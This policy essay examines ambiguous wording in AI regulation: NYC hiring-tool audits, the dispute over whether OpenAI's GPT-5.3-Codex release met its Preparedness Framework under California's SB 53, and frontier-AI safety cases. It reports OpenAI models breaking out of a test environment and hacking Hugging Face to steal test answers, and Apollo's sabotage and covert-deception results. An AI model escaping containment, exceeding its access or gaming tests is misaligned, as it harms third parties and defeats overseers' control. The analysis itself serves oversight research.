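This comparison resembles giving two assessors the same file, and they disagreed widely. But the wording of the law may not be the main reason. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so its staff may have missed things. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations. Every company in the review had published an audit, so the comparison left out employers that had decided they were exempt. It therefore provides some evidence that assessors can reach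 different verdicts under this law, but almost none about the phrase "substantially assist".

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is not very reassuring, since non-compliance with this law could be common and leave little evidence. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical advice, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

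Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP. Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026, has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. With more investigators, DCWP could check employers' claims to be exempt, but neither the study nor the extra money changes the definition employers apply.

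Wright and colleagues propose changing the definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer gives it. An outsider could then often tell from the vendor's product description whether a tool is covered. But employers would also have to pay for audits of tools that barely influence their decisions.

### How people read a published audit

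The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", contrary to what news outlets reported shortly after it took effect, as Gerchick and colleagues recount. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another vendor's dashboard marked every result green, or "clear", based only on test data.

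Test data can have little to do with real applicants. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will usually produce similar rates for every large group, so the ratios will look reassuring whatever the real tool does.

Missing data is more common. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. In the first example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 60 of 120 men. If another 50 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If all 50 were women the tool selected, women would have a higher selection rate than men. Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of extreme assumption, which they concede is unrealistic, to the published ratios and found that 70% of them could be below 0.8. When they assumed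 that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

There is good evidence that some vendors and journalists claimed more than the audits or the law supported, but much less evidence about what applicants believe. The students in Wright and colleagues' study often struggled to find the documents or tell them apart from other notices, and the researchers judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant. Many applicants may never see an audit, and so infer nothing from it.

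An applicant who does find a good ratio still won't know whether the tool can identify people who would do the job well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, considers this the central question about any screening device under US civil rights law. Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the protections against practices that disadvantage a group without a good job-related reason. The impact ratio cannot replace those protections, because a tool that chose applicants by lottery would tend to score close to 1 even though it ignored their ability to do the job.

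The audits also leave out disability, age and pregnancy, and employers don't have to publish comparable figures for human recruiters. Even so, bias in hiring is easier to measure than many harms from AI. Employers make many similar decisions and can count the results, and US employment law already had a formula for comparing them. Developers trying to show that a model will not cause a rare disaster have no such set of outcomes to count.

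## The dispute over OpenAI's safety framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which addresses rare disasters from AI, has no measure comparable to the impact ratio. Under the act, the largest developers write their own safety rules, and the state can penalise them for breaking those rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Within six weeks of the act taking effect, OpenAI and a watchdog group were arguing about what one line of OpenAI's rules meant.

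### How a company's wording becomes the legal test

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to a bill digest on CalMatters. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. These rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue whose models pass a threshold for training compute.

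The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the developer's control. The two numbers are precise, but "foreseeable", "material" and "materially contribute" are vague, and developers have to apply those words before any incident happens.

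Lawmakers left each developer to decide in its framework which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, so an unclear line there can determine whether the company has broken the law. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers also tried to reduce opposition by dropping a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions.

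### The disputed clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three kinds of dangerous capability. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the risks and required safeguards for each threshold. The dispute is about two neighbouring cells in the row for High cybersecurity capability.

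| Column | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might deceive them, hide what it can do or sabotage their research. The clause covers internal deployment because a developer's own staff often use a model heavily before and after its release.

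OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's indicative thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High cybersecurity capability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

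The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI had already addressed this objection in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it did not believe the model had.

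### Which reading fits the text better?

OpenAI has a reasonable case for its reading. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring cell, and that cell mentions long-range autonomy. The reading also makes practical sense, because a model that cannot follow a plan for more than an hour is unlikely to escape from a company's servers, however good it is at hacking.

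The critics have the better textual argument, though. The safeguards cell already has one condition, "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy as a second. Another table in the framework covers long-range autonomy. For a model that has this ability and is High in any tracked category, the proposed response is a safeguards report on misalignment. If the cybersecurity clause also depended on autonomy, it would add very little to that response.

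Autonomy also matters under the critics' reading, because one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would have to support that claim with evidence and list its limitations in a report to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. Under OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy never triggers the duty. The difference matters because OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checks the model's work after the fact, would not be adequate for such a report.

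*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post by an outside reader ten months earlier, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards. It also said that working out the triggers took "exegesis" and that the result was confusing. This supports OpenAI's claim that the framework was hard to follow. But the confusion was mainly about whether autonomy combined with other High capabilities would also trigger the safeguards. The post described cybersecurity as the only category that clearly did, which is closer to the Midas Project's reading than to OpenAI's.

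Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's explanation. "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me," Calvin wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Calvin also thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

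The point about timing is hard to rebut. OpenAI could have added "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the safeguards cell in January, and anyone could then have checked the release against that wording. Instead, it published its interpretation alongside the model whose compliance depended on it. OpenAI may be sincere about what it originally meant, but outsiders can't verify that.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson added that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process.

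The system card could also mislead a quick reader. Its introduction describes the High designation as "activating the associated safeguards", which sounds as if OpenAI had applied everything on the list. The note about misalignment comes near the end. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts it on page 29. (Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so the article is an account from one side of the dispute.)

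### How long is "long-range"?

Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's reading, they would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The definition includes deceiving people when the attack requires it. The definition is reasonably clear in outline, but it doesn't specify how well defended the target is or how often the model has to succeed.

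OpenAI had no agreed test either. It acknowledged in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. The spokesperson said that OpenAI based the conclusion on proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed it.

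The public evidence is mixed, partly because different people measured different things.

| Evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex | Supports long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|
| Irregular, an outside evaluator, found that it completed none of the scenarios in a test of multi-stage attacks | No |
| It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts | Partly, since the networks had few active defences |
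| A US government centre found it still making progress after tens of hours of security analysis | Partly, since human experts were involved |
| An OpenAI developer had it build a design tool in one uninterrupted run of about 25 hours | Yes for duration, but this was not an attack |

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* is the best evidence for OpenAI because it comes closest to the definition. The model often found plausible ways into a system but "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" and did not adapt when its early assumptions were wrong. The 25-hour run in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* is less relevant than it looks, because a cooperative coding project with a detailed specification is much easier to sustain than an attack on a defended network. The run still shows why an ordinary reader might be surprised that the model lacks "long-range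 autonomy".

The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not definitively prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Taken literally, the objection asks for too much, because nobody can conclusively prove such an absence. A stronger version is that OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution on cybersecurity but not on autonomy, where it admitted that its tests were poor. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold, but for autonomy it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability.

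| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability | Yes |
| High cybersecurity capability, plus evidence of long-range autonomy | No |
| High cybersecurity capability, unless OpenAI can rule out long-range autonomy | Probably |

The same model with the same test results can therefore pass or fail, depending on how the framework is read. The evidence is a published dispute rather than an experiment with several independent assessors, but OpenAI has, unusually, agreed that its text allows two readings.

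Another outside test in the system card gives a reason to prefer the cautious approach. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, asked the model to sabotage machine learning work. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and outperformed human practitioners. Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". The tasks were short and the instructions told the model to commit sabotage, so the results do not show that it would do so unprompted or continue for days. Apollo also found low but nonzero rates of covert deception.

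### What happened next

In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny to Fortune that it was investigating the allegation. Fortune's next article on the dispute, in July, mentioned no action by the Attorney General. Neither article reported a ruling that would settle which reading a court would accept.

The most important change was that OpenAI introduced a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a summary of the company's framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

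For a model like GPT-5.3-Codex, the two documents have nearly the same threshold but very different consequences.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Tier 2: the same idea in almost the same words |
| Response | Security controls, plus separate safeguards against misuse and misalignment | "Appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce risks to "acceptable levels" |
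| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale deployment | Covered "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |

The new framework has no counterpart to the disputed clause. If the February case arose again, the Attorney General would have to argue that OpenAI's mitigations were not "appropriate" or that the remaining risk was not "acceptable", and OpenAI would have its own written justification on both points. The framework has separate tiers for loss of control, which include a model's autonomy and its ability to evade monitoring, but OpenAI describes most of those tiers as exploratory and doesn't attach specific safeguards to them.

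The question of autonomy returned in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes Johnston as arguing that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". These were newer models, so the breach doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does make the disputed safeguards seem more important. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Even on the strict reading, the disputed clause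 might not have helped, since a test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment".

The breach also started an argument about the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach it by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the breach but acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because OpenAI might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of the operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this and pointed to an ongoing review.

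OpenAI had promised in February to make what it meant "more explicit in future versions" of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the document and made closer monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time. *Path to Astra* still links to the April 2025 announcement of the framework, but its summary of the cybersecurity threshold refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" and omits the phrase about severity. The summary does not amend the framework, but it suggests that OpenAI did not use the loophole Johnston had identified.

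By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's approach to internally deployed models. These measures cover much of what the disputed clause was about, but a description of current practice is easier to change than a commitment.

### Google and the "experimental" release

Before OpenAI, Google had also relied on the meaning of one word to defend itself. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests. Critics pointed out that Google had promised governments it would publish such information about significant new models. Google answered that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a short model card about three weeks after the release.

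Google's answer has some merit, since developers learn a lot from early users and a full report on a version that may change within weeks could soon be out of date. But the promise was about informing the public, and people could already use the model when Google called it "experimental" to describe its plans. If a developer can postpone a report by choosing a label, the label needs criteria, such as a maximum number of users or days.

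A similar dispute arose in February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems, and its score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied.

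It would be hard to argue that a rise of 53 percentage points was not "material", at least on that benchmark. In its first answer, Google relied instead on what counts as a new model. It later said it had carried out "additional safety evaluations", which would satisfy a promise to evaluate, although outsiders could not see the results. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

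### Why vague promises are safer to make

OpenAI drew criticism because its Preparedness Framework was fairly specific. It named a threshold, a type of safeguard and a setting, so the Midas Project could compare the promise with the system card. A company that had promised only "appropriate mitigations" could have released the same model with the same safeguards and attracted much less criticism. A careful lawyer will recommend promising less if the law punishes companies for breaking promises but lets them make empty ones.

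Anthropic's documents fit this pattern. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a developer under that pressure could more easily declare that its system lacks a capability such as "long-range autonomy" when the term has no agreed threshold.

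xAI's experience shows how exposed a precise promise can be. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had chosen a number. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the rate of lying for the comparison to work.)

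Fines alone probably don't explain the shift to vaguer documents. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI's valuation, by Gallagher's figure, is $730 billion. Bad publicity, lawsuits and having to delay a model while competitors continue are likely to matter more. Lawyers also have ordinary reasons to keep a compliance document general, since it has to stay accurate through many releases and satisfy more than one law. The sequence of events suggests that fear of penalties may have played a part, but neither company has given that as its reason.

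Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that a strength of SB 53 is that it prescribes little, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical rules but doesn't want the companies to write them either, and suggests the body that sets US accounting standards as a model. Gallagher thinks an auditor would help little without better rules, because a company can write itself a framework that is easy to comply with.

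California can still influence how much detail companies provide. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer and published in November, lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices that will shape the state's management of AI risks for years. Its summary does not say how detailed they should be, but it supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify what they claim. That approach requires a minimum of detail, because officials cannot verify "appropriate" safeguards that nobody has specified.

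A state could require developers to make precise promises without dictating how strict those promises are. OpenAI could have written its preferred rule as "misalignment safeguards apply if a model passes cybersecurity test A and completes at least half of the attack scenarios in autonomy test B". This is narrower than the promise its critics read in the framework, and some of them would have called it too weak. But they would have known that when the framework came out in April 2025, and the only question in February 2026 would have been how the model scored. If every large developer had to name its triggers, tests and cut-offs, a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by being vaguer than the others.

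## Safety cases and "acceptable risk" in claims about frontier models

Some developers and government institutes have borrowed the safety case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for autonomous products, to argue that a particular model is safe enough to release with its safeguards switched on. A safety framework such as OpenAI's does not show this.

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety now use them too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote the British Ministry of Defence's definition. Under it, the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must cover "a given application in a given operating environment". For the document checker from the earlier example, a safety case might have these parts:

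| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | The classifier, plus staff who examine doubtful documents |
| Setting | Online account opening at one bank |
| Risk criterion | At most 1 forged document in 1,000 gets through |
| Claim | The system meets that criterion in that setting |
| Argument | The test attacks resemble those of real forgers, and staff catch most of what the classifier misses |
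| Evidence | Results under attack and records of staff decisions |

Someone who doubts the claim can see which part to dispute. The bank might accept every test result and still defeat the argument by objecting that real forgers use printed stickers. If the risk criterion were "an acceptable number of forged documents", the bank could not tell whether the claim was true even if it accepted everything else.

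In separate 2024 papers, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for frontier AI, justifying the idea by its use in other industries. The UK AI Security Institute then made safety cases a research agenda and published several templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### A template and its blanks

The US Department of Defense has a short template for AI systems of all kinds. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 definitions and one top-level claim that every programme should defend. The table breaks down the claim, and its last row covers a phrase from the definition of "assurance".

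| Wording | What the definitions supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "within its defined scope" | Nothing | Which uses and conditions count |
| "achieve its intended outcomes" | Effectiveness is the extent to which a system attains its goals | How often it has to succeed |
| "unacceptable risks" | Risk combines the severity and probability of a mishap | Where acceptable risk ends |
| "throughout its lifecycle" | All phases from design to disposal | Very little |
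| "sufficient confidence" | Nothing | How confident, and on what evidence |

A system is defined as "assured" when "relevant stakeholders" have sufficient confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it. A drone could therefore stop being assured when a more sceptical commander takes over, even if its test results haven't changed.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave many details open so that programmes can use existing standards for risk assessment. They write of "unacceptable" risk because no system is free of risk. That is a fair defence of a template, which someone has to fill in before using it. A finished safety case that still referred to "unacceptable risks" without a limit would have the same problem as the bank's "acceptable number of forged documents".

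Templates for frontier models can have the opposite fault. Feakins and colleagues pick out the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" from the UK institute's template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. "No risk" is precise, but no set of tests could establish it. "Novel" might mean a new technique, a new target or a newly discovered flaw, and "AI System" might or might not include the product's filters. Feakins and colleagues instead object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim, without an argument for why the evidence supports it.

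### Khlaaf and Myers West's objection

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without keeping their engineering meaning. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI.

One of their examples is the "affirmative case", in which a developer argues that its models will not "autonomously" try to "undermine" its safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". None of the three terms is defined or given a numerical threshold. This matters most for "catastrophe", because existing definitions differ widely. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion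 in damage, and concede that the figures are somewhat arbitrary. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under the rubric.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how Google DeepMind's framework used the term. The framework described a robustness target that the developer sets on the basis of a safety case. In established practice, the target is set first, from an analysis of how much risk society will tolerate, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. A developer that works out its target while writing the safety case can choose one the model already meets.

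For contrast, they cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The passage they quote also gives a lower target, stated as both $10^{-8}$ deaths per person per year and 0.1 deaths per million people. These differ by a factor of ten, so one must be a mistake. Readers can't check a phrase like "large-scale catastrophe" for this kind of error.

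Their last criticism is that, in a defence setting, the name "safety case" signals "an alignment with established military standards and terminology" that the companies' frameworks do not have. Officials responsible for managing risk could then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

### How well the objection holds up

Researchers who work on AI safety cases have conceded part of this. Buhl and colleagues wrote that there was "still little clarity" about what safety cases for frontier AI would look like. Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, criticise the AI work at length, but they credit it with rigorous evaluation methods and do not think it aims to produce rubber-stamp documents.

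Some newer work is closer to engineering practice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares its approach with the safety engineering literature and reports that the two agree on how to justify a claim and how to build a large case from smaller ones. It reports as a surprise that, although engineers usually list the hazards first and argue that they have dealt with each, an argument that a model is incapable of "scheming" (secretly working against its developers) did not start from such a list. The paper's full case, for an invented company called RobotCorp, adds a breakdown by risk pathway. This is the researchers' assessment of their own work, and someone must still define "catastrophe" even when a case is better structured.

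Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they imply that established engineering always supplies the number for acceptable risk that AI companies leave out. They define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and explain that engineers reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. "Tolerable" and "reasonably" are as vague as the terms in AI companies' frameworks, and ISO 26262 does not set an acceptable number of deaths.

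Numbers from other industries may also fail to fit. The paper reproduces a scale of safety integrity levels, on which a protective function at level 2 may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. A filter that let through 1% of requests for help with a weapon would just qualify. But an attacker can rephrase a request. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

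$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A sensible criterion for the filter would therefore limit how many determined attackers get through. Developers have much less experience measuring that than engineers have measuring valve failures, which justifies a wide margin of uncertainty around any number they give. It doesn't justify leaving "undermine" undefined, because defining a term requires no statistics.

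Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into "hard standards". In their view, safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. This position is still compatible with the demand for thresholds if a regulator fixes how much risk is acceptable and the developer can choose its argument.

The claim about misled officials is plausible, but Khlaaf and Myers West argue it from the meaning of the term. Researchers could test it directly by showing defence officials the same document under the titles "safety case" and "summary of evaluations" and asking what they thought the developer had checked. In the meantime, developers would lose little by changing the name. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that people can use the same notation for general reasoning under the name "assurance case". Feakins and colleagues agree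 that if no engineering techniques carry over, developers should use a different term for what they are doing.

### When a word changes meaning halfway through

Feakins and colleagues set out the argument that gives AI safety cases much of their appeal. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases, their techniques could transfer to frontier AI, and so frontier AI developers should use safety cases too. The argument works only if "safety case" means much the same thing in both settings. In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until they scrap the system. Many AI safety cases cover only the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of choices engineers made at every stage, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

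Logicians call this kind of shift equivocation. It can make a case look complete because every sentence in it is true under some reading. Here is an invented argument about a coding model:

| Step | What "autonomously" has to mean |
|---|---|
| The model never acts autonomously | A person starts every session |
| A model that never acts autonomously cannot undermine its safeguards unnoticed | A person checks every action |
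| Therefore the model cannot undermine its safeguards unnoticed | The same thing in both of the steps above |

Both premises could be true, and a reviewer who checks them separately may approve both. The gap is visible only when somebody replaces the word with its meaning. "A person starts every session" clearly doesn't imply "a person checks every action", since a session can be as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's 25-hour coding run, which a person also started.

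Traditional safety cases contain similar flaws. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published cases, two on European air traffic and one on storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. They found faulty reasoning in all three and listed 33 types of fallacy, including ambiguity, equivocation and vagueness.

One of the air traffic cases, for a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, claimed "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity. The other three were that someone had specified various parts of the training, which is much easier to show. An auditor could confirm all three and learn nothing about whether the training would work. The waste case claimed a "pessimistic or conservative approach"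 to uncertainty but offered no evidence that the approach was conservative.

These findings weaken the contrast that Khlaaf and Myers West draw between rigorous engineering and loose AI documents. However, the air traffic cases were preliminary versions, and Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments without judging whether the systems were safe.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

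Chinese engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, which can make a shift between the two meanings hard to see. Broadly, safety is about a system harming its surroundings, and security is about threats in those surroundings harming the system. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (English title *Not All anquan Is the Same*), proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security.

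Zhao's main example is a safety case for an automated vehicle, which claims that the system has mitigations for all identified hazardous scenarios. An attacker gets past the signature check on wireless software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception software. The attack is a security problem, but it defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only that the hazard analysis is thorough and never ask for a model of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

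The example is hypothetical, and Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference and can often rely on context. The claim is also misleading partly because of the word "identified". If the engineers never listed the attack as a hazard, the claim is still literally true after the vehicle crashes, whatever language it is written in.

Having two words does not solve the problem either. Kapusta and colleagues describe how an English-speaking organisation could make the reverse mistake. A penetration testing team looks for familiar software flaws, a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability, and neither considers that someone could cause a dangerous movement by feeding the robot's sensors misleading images. Each team still reports a good result under its own term. Zhao would probably agree, since Zhao proposes separating the two ideas and then studying how one affects the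 other. A reviewer can do part of this without new vocabulary by writing next to each claim which kinds of cause it covers, such as "component failures and bad weather, but not attacks".

### Do reviewers agree about what is unclear?

Reviewers need to be able to find loose wording in a safety case, but the study by Greenwell and colleagues suggests they often miss it. Two of the researchers read all three cases independently and, after discussion, agreed on 45 flaws. Their separate counts imply that only 8 of these were found by both reviewers. They attributed 10 flaws to misleading use of language, of which only 2 were found by both. In the case on aircraft separation, each reviewer flagged two ambiguous passages, with no overlap.

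The study aimed to collect as many flaws as possible, not to measure agreement, and one reviewer deliberately stopped marking a flaw that kept recurring. That explains much of the overall gap but not the disagreement over language. This disagreement suggests that a reviewer can easily miss an ambiguity, probably because one meaning seems obvious at the time. Using several reviewers helps but is expensive. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) gives the cost of expert review as a reason for automating part of it.

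In 2024, when only four AI companies had published safety frameworks, Alaga and colleagues proposed grading such frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators. Under the clarity indicator, commitments should be understandable, concise, consistent and "precise (i.e. avoid ambiguous terms)". Otherwise, they argue, two people might read the same framework and come away with different ideas of what the company had promised. OpenAI and the Midas Project later disagreed in this way about what OpenAI's framework had promised.

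The rubric is itself unclear in places. An A requires effort "clearly commensurate with the stakes" and a B requires effort that "appears commensurate", and two fair-minded graders could easily disagree about which applies. The summary table also describes clarity with the question "Are the commitments described comprehensively?", which belongs to the next indicator, comprehensiveness, so a grader who used only the table would grade the wrong thing. Alaga and colleagues warn that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and may produce inconsistent scores. The grades in their paper are for hypothetical frameworks, so they show what results would look like but not how much graders would agree. They suggest that surveys of graders report the variance on each criterion. Wide variance on clarity could mean that some graders had seen a second meaning that others had missed.

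### "Acceptable" risk in the EU code of practice

When Alaga and colleagues wrote the rubric, each developer decided for itself how much risk was acceptable. The EU has since brought these decisions into its regulatory system, but developers still make them.

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains one way to do this. Measure 4.1 of the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to describe and justify how they will determine whether each risk is acceptable. They define "appropriate" tiers of risk by what a model can do, then apply an "appropriate" safety margin. If they find a risk unacceptable, they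 may not go ahead until they have reduced it.

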